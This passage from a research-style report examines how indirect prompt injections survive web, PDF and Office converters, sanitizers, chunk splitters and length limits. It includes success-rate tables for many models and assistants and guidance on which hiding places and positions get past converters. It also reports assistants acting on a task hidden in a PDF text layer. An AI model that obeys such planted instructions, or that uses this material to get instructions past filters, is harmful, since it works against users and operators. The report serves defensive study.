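| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitization greatly reduced attack success for hidden spans, off-screen text and alt text but barely reduced it for zero-width characters, and normalization did the reverse. Taking the better of the two for each carrier gives an average success rate of about 10%. Much of the further drop to 4.7% therefore probably came from the citation rule, which doesn't filter the page.

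Sanitization left the rate for hidden spans well above zero. This may be because about half of the pages in the collection contained the planted text in visible form, which the sanitizer is supposed to keep. The result for zero-width characters is harder to interpret, because Guo and Wei do not say whether the instructions consisted of these characters or only had some mixed in.

These rates depend on whether the model follows an instruction as well as whether the instruction reaches it, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the relative change is more useful than the absolute figures. If a model follows the same share of the instructions that reach it with and without sanitization, the drop from 24.9% to 13.1% means that sanitization removed roughly 47% of the instructions that would otherwise have reached it. The effect was similar on 2,350 pages from real blogs, forums and product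 documentation, where sanitization lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 12.0%.

Sanitization added 31 milliseconds to a typical query of about a second, and normalization added 5. With both turned on, search results became slightly worse, and the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points.

### Hidden text that belongs on the page

Plenty of hidden text is legitimate. Google forbids hiding text to manipulate search rankings, but its policy allows collapsible sections, tabs, slideshows, tooltips and text for screen readers. A page may use display:none to hide either a planted instruction or the answer to a common question, and a filter that looks only at visibility cannot tell the two apart.

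On a support page that shows only the questions until a visitor clicks on one, deleting hidden text could remove all the answers. A trash-can button may be named "Delete" only in a label for screen readers, and a browsing agent without that label would have to guess what the button does. Alt text may be the only description of a chart that a text-based model receives. The loss was two percentage points in Guo and Wei's test, but it could be much larger on a site that keeps most of its content in collapsible sections.

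A rule that deletes invisible text can delete all the text a parser would extract from a scanned PDF. To make a scan searchable, software often puts the words it recognizes in an invisible layer over the picture of the page. Comparing the extracted text with OCR of the page avoids this problem because the words in the invisible layer also appear in the picture.

Even browser developers have disagreed about what counts as visible. According to a bug report for WebKit, Safari's browser engine, WebKit's built-in visibility test classified a form field inside a closed section as visible, while Firefox and Chromium classified it as hidden. A filter that relied on this test could have kept the field in one browser and deleted it in another.

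Operators can keep some of the text a filter finds instead of deleting it all. They can expand collapsed sections before extracting the text, or store hidden text in a separate field so that later software can identify its source. Liu and Ming recommend comparing a flagged PDF's text with its rendered pages before deciding what to do, since many unusual files are harmless. Their scanner flagged 6.81% of the academic papers because of their fonts, and the 30 of these papers they inspected were all harmless.

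### Instructions in plain sight

None of these visibility filters removes an instruction written in ordinary visible text. Guo and Wei found that commands in visible body text accounted for 49% of the attacks that succeeded despite their defenses. In Lan and Kaul's test, the style filter on its own let 86.9% of attacks through, and most of those did not rely on hidden text.

On the public web, where most known planted instructions are hidden, a good visibility filter would still remove many of them. But hiding an instruction helps only by keeping people from seeing it, and it gives the filter something to detect. If Elliott had typed his instruction in ordinary black letters, it would have passed every visibility check described here, but the judge and the opposing lawyers could have read it as soon as they opened the motion.

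## How do PDF and Office converters change what the model reads?

PDF and Office files often don't store their words even roughly in the order people read them, whereas the source of a web page usually does. A PDF page is a set of drawing commands, and a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a bundle of smaller files that refer to one another. A converter has to assemble continuous text from these parts, and two converters can get different words, in a different order, from the same file.

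### Three ways to read a PDF

To put a word on a page, a PDF selects a font and a position, then lists by number the glyphs, or letter shapes, to draw. Number 82 may draw an R in one font and a comma in another. So that people can search and copy the text, a font normally includes a map from its numbers to Unicode characters. A viewer draws the shapes, but a converter extracts the text using only the map. Liu and Ming point out that the PDF standard doesn't require the map to match the shapes. If the map is missing, a converter may go by the names of the glyphs or treat the numbers themselves as characters, and different converters guess differently. A PDF can also attach replacement text to part of a page, mainly for accessibility, and only some converters use it.

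The text a program can recover this way is called the text layer. Its order is uncertain too, because the drawing commands can come in any order. The software that made a table may have written it column by column, and a converter that follows the file's order will separate each label from its value. Other converters sort the words by position. Metadata, such as the title, author and keywords, is stored apart from the page, and only some converters return it. *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs, arXiv, and More* (Luo, Zhang and Zhong, 2026) showed that someone can make the extracted text differ from the visible page in any way they like without breaking the PDF standard, and can also use metadata to mislead automated systems.

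Software can also skip the text layer and render each page as an image, then run OCR on it or give it to a vision model, a language model that accepts images. Suppose an invoice has a printed paragraph, a line of white type, a photo of a handwritten note and some keywords in its metadata. Text extraction returns the paragraph and the white line. OCR returns the paragraph and perhaps part of the handwriting. A vision model usually handles handwriting and layout better, but it may skip or paraphrase small print. The keywords reach the model only if the software reads the metadata separately. An instruction in the white line would therefore reach the model only through text extraction, and one in the photo only through a page image. Some systems send both the extracted text and the page images, so both instructions can get through.

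### Twenty-five gaps between page and text

Liu and Ming looked for ways that text extracted from a PDF can differ from what the page shows. They used an AI model to search a machine-readable version of the PDF standard for places where two programs might handle a file differently. From the results, they built 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF programs, which returned different text for 72 of the groups. Many of these had the same cause, so the researchers reduced them to 25 distinct gaps. In each one, the page looks normal but at least one converter returns text that doesn't match it. Eleven gaps involve hidden text, three replace visible words with other words, three depend on the order of the drawing commands, and eight depend on incomplete font information.

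None of the test files contained an instruction. The text that differed from the page was a harmless false claim or a changed answer, and the researchers checked whether it appeared in the converter's output and in the model's reply. The results still help estimate whether a planted instruction would survive conversion, because a converter generally treats the words of an instruction like any other words, but they provide no evidence about whether a model would obey it.

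Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF programs, and each returned text that differed from the page for some of the 25 gaps. Adobe Acrobat did this for nine gaps, the fewest, followed by LlamaParse, a converter made for AI systems, with ten. PyPDF, a common Python package, did it for 20, and Pdfium, the PDF engine in Chrome, for 22.

For planted instructions, the gaps that involve hidden text matter most, because changed word order or garbled letters would more likely break an instruction than deliver it. Six of the 16 programs are text extractors or document converters that feed AI systems. With eleven hiding methods tested on each of these six, hidden text came through in 58 of 66 cases. White text, which Elliott used, came through in 15 of the 16 programs. Replacement text came through in none of the six and in only five of the other ten. Only three of those ten returned text placed beyond the edge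 of the page.

The researchers then sent test documents to seven commercial AI services through their APIs. They counted a gap as exposed if the model repeated the false text as part of the document in at least one of ten calls. Each service exposed between 12 and 21 gaps. Of the 169 combinations of test and service that produced the false text at all, 161 did so in at least eight of ten calls. With the gaps removed from the files, none of 1,260 runs produced the false text. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 repeated the hidden text for all eleven hiding methods, Gemini 3 for ten and Kimi K2.6 for seven.

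### The same model by another route

How many of the 25 gaps a service exposed depended heavily on whether the file came through its API or its own web chat. The table shows both counts for each service.

| Service | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (different models) | 17 | 13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
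| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 exposed only 17 gaps when Liu and Ming reached it through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the next version, GPT-5.5, exposed 18 through OpenAI's API. Neither setup still passed on text that was beyond the edge of the page, almost zero in size or squashed to zero height, which suggests that someone had added a filter for text with impossible geometry. Three Anthropic models of different sizes exposed the same 15 gaps, so they probably shared a converter. Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on the user's own computer, still put the differing text into the prompt for 16 and 17 gaps respectively.

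Many systems also have a fallback route for files that the main one handles badly or at too high a cost. Gemini's web chat apparently switched to text extraction on the 120-page files, where it exposed nine more gaps than Gemini's API had on one-page files. An operator who tested the web chat with a short PDF would have concluded that hidden text does not reach the model. A blind attacker who happened to plant an instruction in a long annual report would have got it to the model without knowing that the fallback existed.

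In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an algebra quiz with five numbered problems and an optional challenge, and asking for a complete answer sheet. One version of the PDF had a sixth problem in its text layer that did not appear on the page. Both assistants noted that the problem was not part of the visible quiz, and both solved it. The text layer also contained requests to state which model was answering, produce a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly complied with those. At least some of the hidden text therefore reached both assistants, and they acted on the part that looked like the work their user had asked for. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens.

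### Inside an Office file

A current Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of XML files, which use tags much as HTML does. A Word document keeps its main text in one of these files and its headers, footers, footnotes and comments in others. In a spreadsheet, a cell may contain 1,000,000 while a number format in another file makes Excel display $1,000. A PowerPoint slide is a set of boxes with coordinates, and the speaker notes are stored separately. Text can also appear in image descriptions, shape names, hidden sheets and document properties.

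*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a study published in November 2026 by Penghui Li of Nanyang Technological University, divides a converter's work into three decisions. Selection determines which parts of the file the converter reads and whether it leaves out hidden text. Interpretation determines whether it applies display rules, such as whether it outputs a spreadsheet value as the stored 1,000,000 or the displayed $1,000. Serialization puts the pieces in order, which is hard for a slide because the file records each box's position but not the reading order.

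Selection matters most for a planted instruction, because it can drop the instruction. Serialization can scramble an instruction spread over several text boxes, but it leaves an instruction in a single box intact. Interpretation mainly affects values such as numbers and dates.

### Marked text in ten converters

Li tested ten open-source converters that developers commonly use with language models. Li first analyzed the source code of three of the underlying packages to list the parts of an Office file that they can read. One of them, openpyxl, can read 682 kinds of XML element. Because a program may not output everything it can read, Li then built files with a different marker string in each place that can hold text. Li ran the converters on these files and searched the output for the markers to find which places' text would reach a model. Li also classified each place as visible or invisible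 to someone who opens the file in the normal view, which excludes speaker notes and image descriptions.

At least one converter differed from what a person sees in 31 places. In 19 of these, converters read content that is hidden from a person, and in the other 12 they dropped visible content. For each format, the table shows how many of these places differed, as a range across the converters.

| Format | Converters | Invisible places read | Visible places dropped |
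|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 5 | 4 to 9 of 10 | 0 to 1 of 1 |
| Word | 6 | 1 to 3 of 4 | 1 to 6 of 8 |
| Excel | 7 | 1 to 4 of 5 | 0 to 3 of 3 |

PowerPoint converters mostly err by including text that isn't visible on the slides. Microsoft's markitdown returned text from nine such places, including speaker notes, hidden slides and the area beyond the edge of the slide. With Word files, the more common error is leaving out visible text. Two converters, python-docx and Unstructured, dropped six kinds of it, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. In Excel files, converters returned hidden sheets and rows, but several dropped visible chart text.

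The converters also differed in how they presented the text they kept. On a slide with four boxes in two rows, the five PowerPoint converters produced three different orders, and only Docling's matched the order a person would read them in. For a cell that stored 1,000,000 but displayed $1,000, six of the seven Excel converters returned the stored value, while Apache Tika returned the displayed one. All six Word converters correctly joined a word that the file stored in two pieces. Word often splits text this way during editing, but these splits would not break an ordinary planted instruction.

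An operator could not simply reject files that use these places. In a sample of 2,229 real Office files, Li found speaker notes in 71% of the presentations. Of the Word documents, 56% had footers and 7% had hidden text.

### Eight assistants and agents

Li also built five kinds of misleading document, again without instructions, and gave them to four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. Each document contained a false claim in hidden text, a safety limit in a footer that many converters skip, a number that Excel displays differently from the stored value, a contract clause in text boxes that converters reorder, or hidden letters that reverse the meaning of a visible word. An attempt succeeded if the system's answer followed the misleading reading without mentioning a discrepancy. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

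| System | Hidden claim | Missed footer | Stored number | Reordered clause | Hidden letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Google Antigravity | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

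Overall, 64% of the 400 trials succeeded. The hidden-claim and missed-footer columns bear most on planted instructions. Gemini, GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex always repeated the claim hidden from human readers and always missed the visible footer. ChatGPT did the reverse. An instruction in a footer would therefore have reached ChatGPT but probably not Gemini, while one hidden in the body would have reached Gemini but perhaps not ChatGPT. The zeros for hidden text are ambiguous, because a system that received the claim and warned the user about it would also score zero.

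Li attributes the differences mainly to conversion. To test this, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the text that markitdown extracted from four of the five documents. All three models gave the misleading answer in every trial, and the correct one when they received text extracted from a clean version of the file. The comparison between products is less controlled, since the chat assistants and the coding agents received different requests. Still, the coding agents' logs fit Li's explanation. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, and they were misled in less than a quarter of their trials. Copilot CLI and Codex relied on standard text extraction and were misled in more than four fifths of theirs.

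An agent may also choose a different tool each time. In Notion, a document application that lets users pick a model, every model started from extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only that text and gave the misleading answer in all 50 of their trials. Grok 4.6 also had a vision model read the displayed document and never gave the misleading answer. The model therefore partly determines the pipeline, and even the operator may not know in advance whether hidden text will survive.

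### Rebuilding what a person sees

Prism, Li's proposed defense, has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part uses the Office standard to determine what a person would see. It leaves out hidden text, applies number formats and includes the headers, footers and footnotes that the document uses. It removes white text only if the page background is also white. For anything that depends on layout, the slow part renders the document in two programs, has a vision model read both images and compares the results. If the results differ, it reports the passage as ambiguous.

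The fast part takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. The slow part takes about 12 seconds. Only about 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents in Li's sample would need the slow part, but 99% of presentations would.

Prism recovered the visible content in all five original documents and in 28 variations of four of them. On the marker files for Word and Excel, its fast part returned no text from 17 invisible places and recovered all ten kinds of visible text in Word. When Li used it only to check another converter's output, it flagged 5 of 193 ordinary documents (2.6%), several of which did contain text outside the visible area.

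These files resemble the ones Li designed Prism for, so they are a fairly easy test. Half-point type got past the fast part, and Li has not tested whether the slow part would catch it. Text that matches the color of a background image might also get through. The fast part does not yet handle PowerPoint content or chart text in Excel. An attacker could also use visible text to try to influence the vision model that reads the page.

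Li built Prism to counter misleading content, and it would also remove a planted instruction hidden in the body of a Word document. But a more faithful converter lets more visible instructions through. Prism would pass on a visible instruction in a footer, for example, while python-docx drops it.

### Choosing a carrier blind

A test from July 2025 gives a rough idea of how often an attacker would succeed without knowing the converter. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested 19 techniques for adding or distorting content in Word, HTML and PDF files against five popular document loaders, the components that read files into a RAG system. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. They also reported high success rates on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM. The 74.4% figure includes techniques that garble existing text,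 which would not deliver an instruction, and the loaders may have changed since. But if that rate roughly holds for hidden instructions, an attacker who picked a technique at random would have had about a three in four chance of getting past a loader.

An attacker's odds are worse in some Office formats. Li's Word files had four invisible places that at least one converter read, and on average the converters read 42% of them. The rate was 60% for Excel and 66% for PowerPoint. The Word and Excel files also had eight invisible places that no converter read, so an attacker who chose among every possible place would do even worse.

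Developers tend to use the same few converters, however, so attackers need not choose at random. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) traced which packages popular AI projects call by default to read Office files. Haystack, RAGFlow, R2R, Dify, Verba and CrewAI all use python-docx for Word documents, while AutoGen uses markitdown. According to Li, both packages return hidden text in the body of a document. The projects may add their own code around these packages, but an attacker who has never seen the target can still make a good guess about how it reads files.

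Differences between converters therefore mostly hinder instructions planted in unusual places. An instruction in a PDF's replacement text or a Word footer reaches the model in some systems but not others. Ordinary body text gets through in almost every system, and so does white text in a PDF if the system reads the text layer.

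## When do chunk boundaries and length limits cut a planted instruction?

Even if a converter passes on white text in full, the model may receive only part of the document. A RAG system cuts the text into chunks and selects a few of them, and a browsing tool may stop after a set number of characters. Either step can split a planted instruction or leave it out, depending mostly on the instruction's length and its position in the document.

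### Where splitters cut

A fixed-size splitter cuts text after a set number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. For example, it might put the first 512 tokens in one chunk and the next 512 in another. (In English, a token averages about four characters.) If the operator sets an overlap, the text at the end of each chunk also appears at the start of the next.

A sentence-based splitter adds whole sentences to a chunk until the next one would not fit. It cuts inside a sentence only if that sentence is longer than a chunk. A structure-based splitter cuts at headings, paragraphs, table rows or slides, so it needs a converter that preserves them, such as one that outputs Markdown. If a section is too long for one chunk, the splitter usually splits it by sentence or at a fixed length.

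A fixed-size splitter might cut Elliott's hidden text mid-sentence. A sentence-based splitter would keep each sentence whole but might put two of them in different chunks. A structure-based one would probably keep the text together with the caption above it.

Systems also differ in whether they split a document before or after embedding it, which is the step that converts text into numbers representing its meaning for search. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li et al., 2026) compares the two orders. Early chunking splits the document first and embeds each chunk separately. In late chunking, the embedding model reads the entire document and produces numbers for every token, which are then divided among the chunks. A splitter with the same settings produces the same pieces of text either way, but under late chunking the numbers for a chunk also reflect the rest of the document, which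 can change whether a search finds that chunk.

### The chance of staying whole

A short calculation gives the chance that a fixed-size splitter keeps a passage in one piece. Let the chunks be *C* tokens long with an overlap of *O* tokens, and the passage be *L* tokens long, starting at a random point far from either end of the document.

A new chunk starts every *C* − *O* tokens. Of the chunks that start at or before the passage, only the latest matters, because the others end sooner. Let *r* be the distance from the start of that chunk to the start of the passage. It is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *C* − *O*. The passage fits if *r* + *L* is at most *C*, so *r* can be at most *C* − *L*. This gives:

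```
P(whole) = 1                    if L ≤ O
P(whole) = (C − L) / (C − O)    if O < L ≤ C
P(whole) = 0                    if L > C
```

A passage no longer than the overlap always stays whole in at least one chunk. If one chunk ends in the middle of the passage, the next chunk starts early enough to contain all of it.

If a document is split into 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap, a 200-token passage has a 312/384 (81%) chance of staying whole in at least one chunk. Without the overlap, the chance is 312/512 (61%). The overlap roughly halves the risk of breaking the passage, from 39% to 19%.

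*Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists the chunk settings documented for four widely used products in August 2026. The Azure figures are Microsoft's recommendation and the others are defaults. The last four columns show the formula's results for passages of different lengths. The list gives no overlap for Google Agent Search, so its row uses an overlap of zero.

| Product | Chunk size (tokens) | Overlap (tokens) | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens | 800 tokens |
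|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Agent Search | 500 | not listed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Azure AI Search | 512 | 128 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Google RAG Engine | 1,024 | 256 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| LlamaIndex SentenceSplitter | 1,024 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

Most planted instructions on the public web are short enough to pass through any of these settings uncut. The ten most widespread templates in Khodayari and colleagues' collection account for about 73% of its planted instructions. Six of the ten are a single sentence, and the longest has fewer than 40 words, not counting the text that fills its blanks. That is around 50 tokens, well below the three overlaps in the table. Even without overlap, a 500-token splitter would cut an instruction of that length only about one time in ten. Chunk boundaries are more likely to cut long instructions, such as ones that include a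 cover story or several steps.

Repeating the instruction also lowers the risk that every copy gets split. If each of Elliott's two copies had been 200 tokens long and the splitter had used 512-token chunks without overlap, a copy at a random position would have had a 39% chance of being split. Two copies at unrelated positions would both have been split about 15% of the time.

### Why real splitters behave differently

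The formula assumes the instruction's position is random, but an instruction at the top of a document stays whole if it fits in one chunk, because the first chunk always starts there. With 512-token chunks, a 200-token instruction stays whole if it begins anywhere in the first 312 tokens. Elliott's first copy, just under the caption, probably did. An instruction at the end of a document can still be cut, because the last boundary before the end can fall anywhere. Many emails, reviews and job listings are shorter than one chunk, so they aren't split.

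The other assumption, that cuts fall without regard to the text, fails for most splitters in use. A sentence-based splitter never breaks a one-sentence instruction of ordinary length, whatever the overlap, but it can easily separate the sentences of a longer instruction. A splitter that gives every paragraph its own chunk always breaks an instruction that spans two paragraphs, even if it has only 30 words. The overlap can also be smaller than its setting when a splitter repeats only whole sentences, because the last sentence may not fit. LlamaIndex's splitter works with sentences, so its row in the table is only a rough guide.

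An instruction can survive being split between chunks. If one chunk contains the whole command and the next only the reasons for it, the command still works. The search may also select both chunks, and some systems automatically add the neighbors of any chunk they select. The formula gives the chance that the text stays in one piece, so it somewhat underestimates the chance that the instruction's meaning survives.

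### Whole but not retrieved

An instruction that stays whole still has to be in a chunk that the search selects. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) ran an early test that covered both splitting and selection. They used an optimization program to generate triggers, strings of odd-looking text that make a model more likely to carry out the instruction they surround. They then simulated a RAG system up to the point where it selects chunks. An attempt succeeded only if the selected chunks contained the complete planted text, including the trigger.

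The second failure usually came from the surrounding text. The researchers placed each instruction in an ordinary passage about the question's topic so that the search would find it. If the splitter separated the instruction from the passage, the instruction ended up in a chunk mostly unrelated to the question. The instruction could also change the passage's meaning so much that the search no longer ranked the passage highly.

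With 500-character chunks, the generated triggers and their instructions reached the model's input about 80% of the time. Handwritten triggers from earlier work did worse, mainly because they contained line breaks, which the generated triggers did not. The writers had used blank lines to separate the instruction from the text before it, but most splitters cut at blank lines when they can.

Chunk size had the largest effect. Small chunks split the planted text more often and left less room for the surrounding passage. Triggers that barely changed the passage's embedding worked better with small chunks, but this advantage shrank as chunks grew or as the system selected more of them.

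Pasquini and colleagues described 500 characters, or about 125 tokens, as the usual default chunk size at the time. The chunk sizes in the table above are four to eight times as large, so an instruction of the same length should now be split less often.

In a separate test that skipped the pipeline, the triggers worked 91% of the time on average across four open models. Multiplying this by the survival rate, as in the formula for the attack success rate, gives about 73% for the whole system. This assumes that triggers that survive the pipeline work as often as they did in the separate test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attackers had full access to them, although they did not know the application's task or prompt. A blind attacker would also have to guess the topic of the question.

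### What chunking does to search relevance

More recent work on chunking mostly concerns poisoned passages, which contain false information meant to change a RAG system's answer. They need not contain any command. Many methods for writing them tune a whole document to match a particular question, and Nie and colleagues examined what happens to that match when a splitter cuts the document up. They defined a signal retention rate:

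```
retention = highest similarity between the question and any one chunk
            ---------------------------------------------------------
            similarity between the question and the whole document
```

A rate of 1 means at least one chunk matches the question as well as the whole document did. In tests, rerankers reliably promoted chunks with a rate of at least 0.70.

At a chunk size of 128, three older methods had median rates of 0.32, 0.30 and 0.34, and none of their 100 test documents reached 0.70. At a chunk size of 512, their medians were roughly 0.7. The researchers then wrote documents with chunking in mind, using a method that tries several chunk sizes, shifts the boundaries at random and rewards documents whose pieces each answer the question. This method reached a median of 0.81 at size 128 and 0.95 at size 512.

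Attack success rates followed a similar pattern. Without chunking or reranking, the older methods made the model give the false answer in 84% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and question set. With both steps added, the older methods succeeded in 12% to 37% of cases, and the researchers' own method in 89% to 96%. Their method also stayed above 70% under late chunking at every chunk size they tested. With the smallest chunks, its success rate was about ten percentage points lower under late chunking than under early chunking, probably because blending in the rest of the document weakened each chunk's match with the question.

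It is harder to tell how much of the recovery came from anticipating boundaries, because the paper's figures conflict. Without the part of the method that shifts boundaries, success on one set of questions fell 31 points in the results table, from 92% to 61%, but the text reports a drop of only 11 points.

The steep losses also come from unusually small chunks. Nie and colleagues measured size in characters, and 128 characters is about 20 words. Their largest size, 512 characters, is about a quarter of the 512 tokens that Microsoft recommends. Chen and colleagues used the recommended size, with an overlap of 128 tokens, and found no loss. They planted 60 documents promoting false claims in a collection of two million. With chunking, the share of questions for which the search selected at least one planted document went from 74.0% to 75.1%, and the attack success rate went from 31.3% to 31.5%.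 Their shorter documents, of 430 to 500 tokens, generally fit in one chunk, and the longer ones, of 580 to 650 tokens, needed only a few.

The attackers in the two studies also had different knowledge of the target system. Nie's attacker had copies of models similar to the ones in the system but did not know its exact chunk settings. Chen's attacker knew only which type of search index the system used and could not see the questions in advance, which is closer to the position of a blind content attacker.

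Retention measures search relevance, not whether an instruction is intact. Suppose a lawyer asks why Elliott wanted a default. A chunk with his main argument and half of the hidden text would match that question well, but the instruction would be incomplete. If a chunk held all of the hidden text and little else, the instruction would be whole but the chunk would match poorly. A planted instruction needs to be complete in a chunk that also matches the question, whereas a false claim can often succeed with a single relevant sentence.

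Late chunking may even help an instruction get retrieved when it has nothing to do with the question. Its chunk would take on some of the meaning of the surrounding document, so a question about that document might retrieve it. Nie and colleagues tested only passages that already answered the question, and the same blending made those harder to retrieve.

### A limited number of places

The search also limits how many chunks it passes on, a number usually written as *k*. In Chen and colleagues' tests, *k* was five, so an instruction in the sixth-best chunk would be lost, just as if the converter had dropped it.

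With a fixed budget, an attacker's documents face more competition as the collection grows. Chen's group tested two older poisoning methods on new questions about the targeted topic. With PoisonedRAG, the share of questions for which the search selected at least one poisoned document fell from 90.8% in a collection of 10,000 documents to 9.6% in one of 100,000. With Topic-FlipRAG, which tries to cover a whole topic, it fell from 93.7% with 10,000 documents to 9.2% with 500,000. Both methods did much better on the questions their documents were built for, but a blind attacker does not know what users will ask.

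The search index can cause further losses. Comparing a question with every document takes too long in a large collection, so many systems use an index such as HNSW, which examines only some documents by following links between similar ones. In a collection of a million documents, Topic-FlipRAG's retrieval rate was 17.4 percentage points lower under HNSW than under a full search, even for questions the attack was prepared for.

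These results apply to large collections in which many documents cover the same topic. The file for a single lawsuit may contain a few hundred documents, only one of which may be the plaintiff's motion for default. A question about that motion would probably retrieve several of its chunks, whether or not Elliott had written them to rank well.

### Length limits without a search

A tool that opens a page for an assistant usually has no index to search. It passes on the text up to a length limit. The simplest way to apply the limit is to keep the start and drop the rest. Other software keeps the start and the end and drops the middle, which suits long command output because the error message often comes last.

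Suppose a page contains 60,000 characters of text, with an 800-character instruction (about 200 tokens) at a random point. If the tool keeps the first 20,000 characters, the whole instruction survives about 32% of the time. If it keeps the first and last 10,000, the chance is about 31%, but only this second rule keeps an instruction in the last paragraph. Elliott placed his two copies near the top and at the end, so at least one would normally have survived under either rule.

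A tool can also divide the text into windows and let the agent ask for more. Cloudflare released such a tool in October 2026. According to *web_fetch Tool* (Foroudian, 2026), it converts web pages, PDFs and some Office files to formats such as Markdown and by default returns up to 20,000 characters at a time. Each response also gives the total length and the position from which the agent can continue.

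The 60,000-character page would take three windows. An agent that finds the answer in the first has little reason to request the others, but one that has to summarize the whole page will probably read all three. Whether the planted instruction reaches the model can therefore depend on the task. If the windows do not overlap, the formula gives the 800-character instruction a 96% chance of staying whole. If a boundary does split it, an agent that reads on still receives both halves, in separate responses.

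The effect of a length limit also depends on whether the software applies it before or after converting the page to text. The source of a web page often begins with metadata, scripts and styling. If the limit applies to the raw source, these can take up so much of it that most of the visible text is cut off, so an instruction in the meta description would reach the model while one in the article would not. A limit on the converted text usually has the opposite effect. Without any limit, the input may exceed the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, as happened with some of the HTML and raw responses in Khodayari and colleagues' tests.

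### How many instructions come early

Khodayari and colleagues report that about 53% of the planted instructions they found were in HTTP headers or the early part of the HTML. They interpret this placement as a strategy to get software to read the instructions first. At first glance, it also suggests that most of these instructions would survive a length limit that keeps the start of the input.

However, headers alone account for 51% of the collection, so early HTML adds only about two percentage points. Most converters never receive headers, so for them the figure has almost no bearing on truncation. It matters for systems that read the raw response from the top, because headers come first and a length limit would almost never remove them. A simpler explanation for their popularity is that a site operator can add a header to every page by changing one setting.

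The evidence of early placement is clearer for visible instructions. Of the 236 that people could see, 69% were at the top left of the page, and at most 1.3% were in sidebars or footers. A length limit that keeps the start of the page would let most of these visible instructions through, but they make up less than 2% of the collection.

### Position and obedience

An instruction's position in the text that reaches the model can also affect whether the model obeys it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same instructions at the start, middle or end of files, messages and web pages that agents opened during long tasks. They counted only trials in which the agent had read the instruction, so the attack success rates in the table measure how often agents obeyed the instruction, not how often it reached them.

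| Type of task | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

The end had the highest rate in all three, though in coding the difference was negligible. Guo and colleagues suggest that text near the end has more influence because the agent has read it more recently. In another experiment, with 1,440 workflow tests, they varied the order in which the agent opened the applications. The order made little difference, so recency may matter within a document but not much between documents.

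The type of file mattered more than where the instruction appeared in it. GPT-5.4 followed instructions in a project's documentation, such as a README, 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in a code or data file.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with academic papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Instructions in the middle or at the end worked more often than those at the front, and the difference was clearest in code review and email summaries. These results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The paper does not report the effect of position for the much newer GPT-5.6, although the benchmark's default attack, in which the planted text claims to come from someone with authority, still succeeded 61% of the time on that model.

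*ToolHazard* (2026) also found that planted instructions succeeded more often in the later fields of a tool's response. However, they worked better when the agent encountered them at earlier steps in the task. An instruction may therefore work best near the end of a response that the agent receives early in the task.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false memories in AI agents, contradicts the finding that planted text works best at the end of a document. It tested five positions. With the model Kimi K2.6, planted text aimed at the model's general behavior succeeded in 53% to 61% of trials when placed inside the document, but in only 6% at the very beginning and 3% at the very end. With GPT-5.5, success rates ranged from 3% to 8% and were again slightly higher inside the document. The tests used a defense called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model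 can tell it from its user's request. The marking might make commands at the edges of a document easier to notice, which could explain the difference from the other studies, but the experiment did not test this.

Together, these studies suggest that models are usually less likely to obey an instruction planted at the very start. The effect was large for GPT-4o and Kimi K2.6 but only a few percentage points for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

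Truncation instead favors instructions at the start when the length limit keeps the start of a document and removes the end. In the tool-use test, instructions at the start worked about 77% as often as those at the end. If a length limit had cut off the end of more than roughly a quarter of the documents, instructions at the start would have succeeded more often overall. An attacker who cannot see the limit does not know which position will work better.

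An instruction's position in the original document matters less in a RAG system, because the software orders the selected chunks, often by how well they match the question. The last paragraph of a motion may therefore come first in the prompt.

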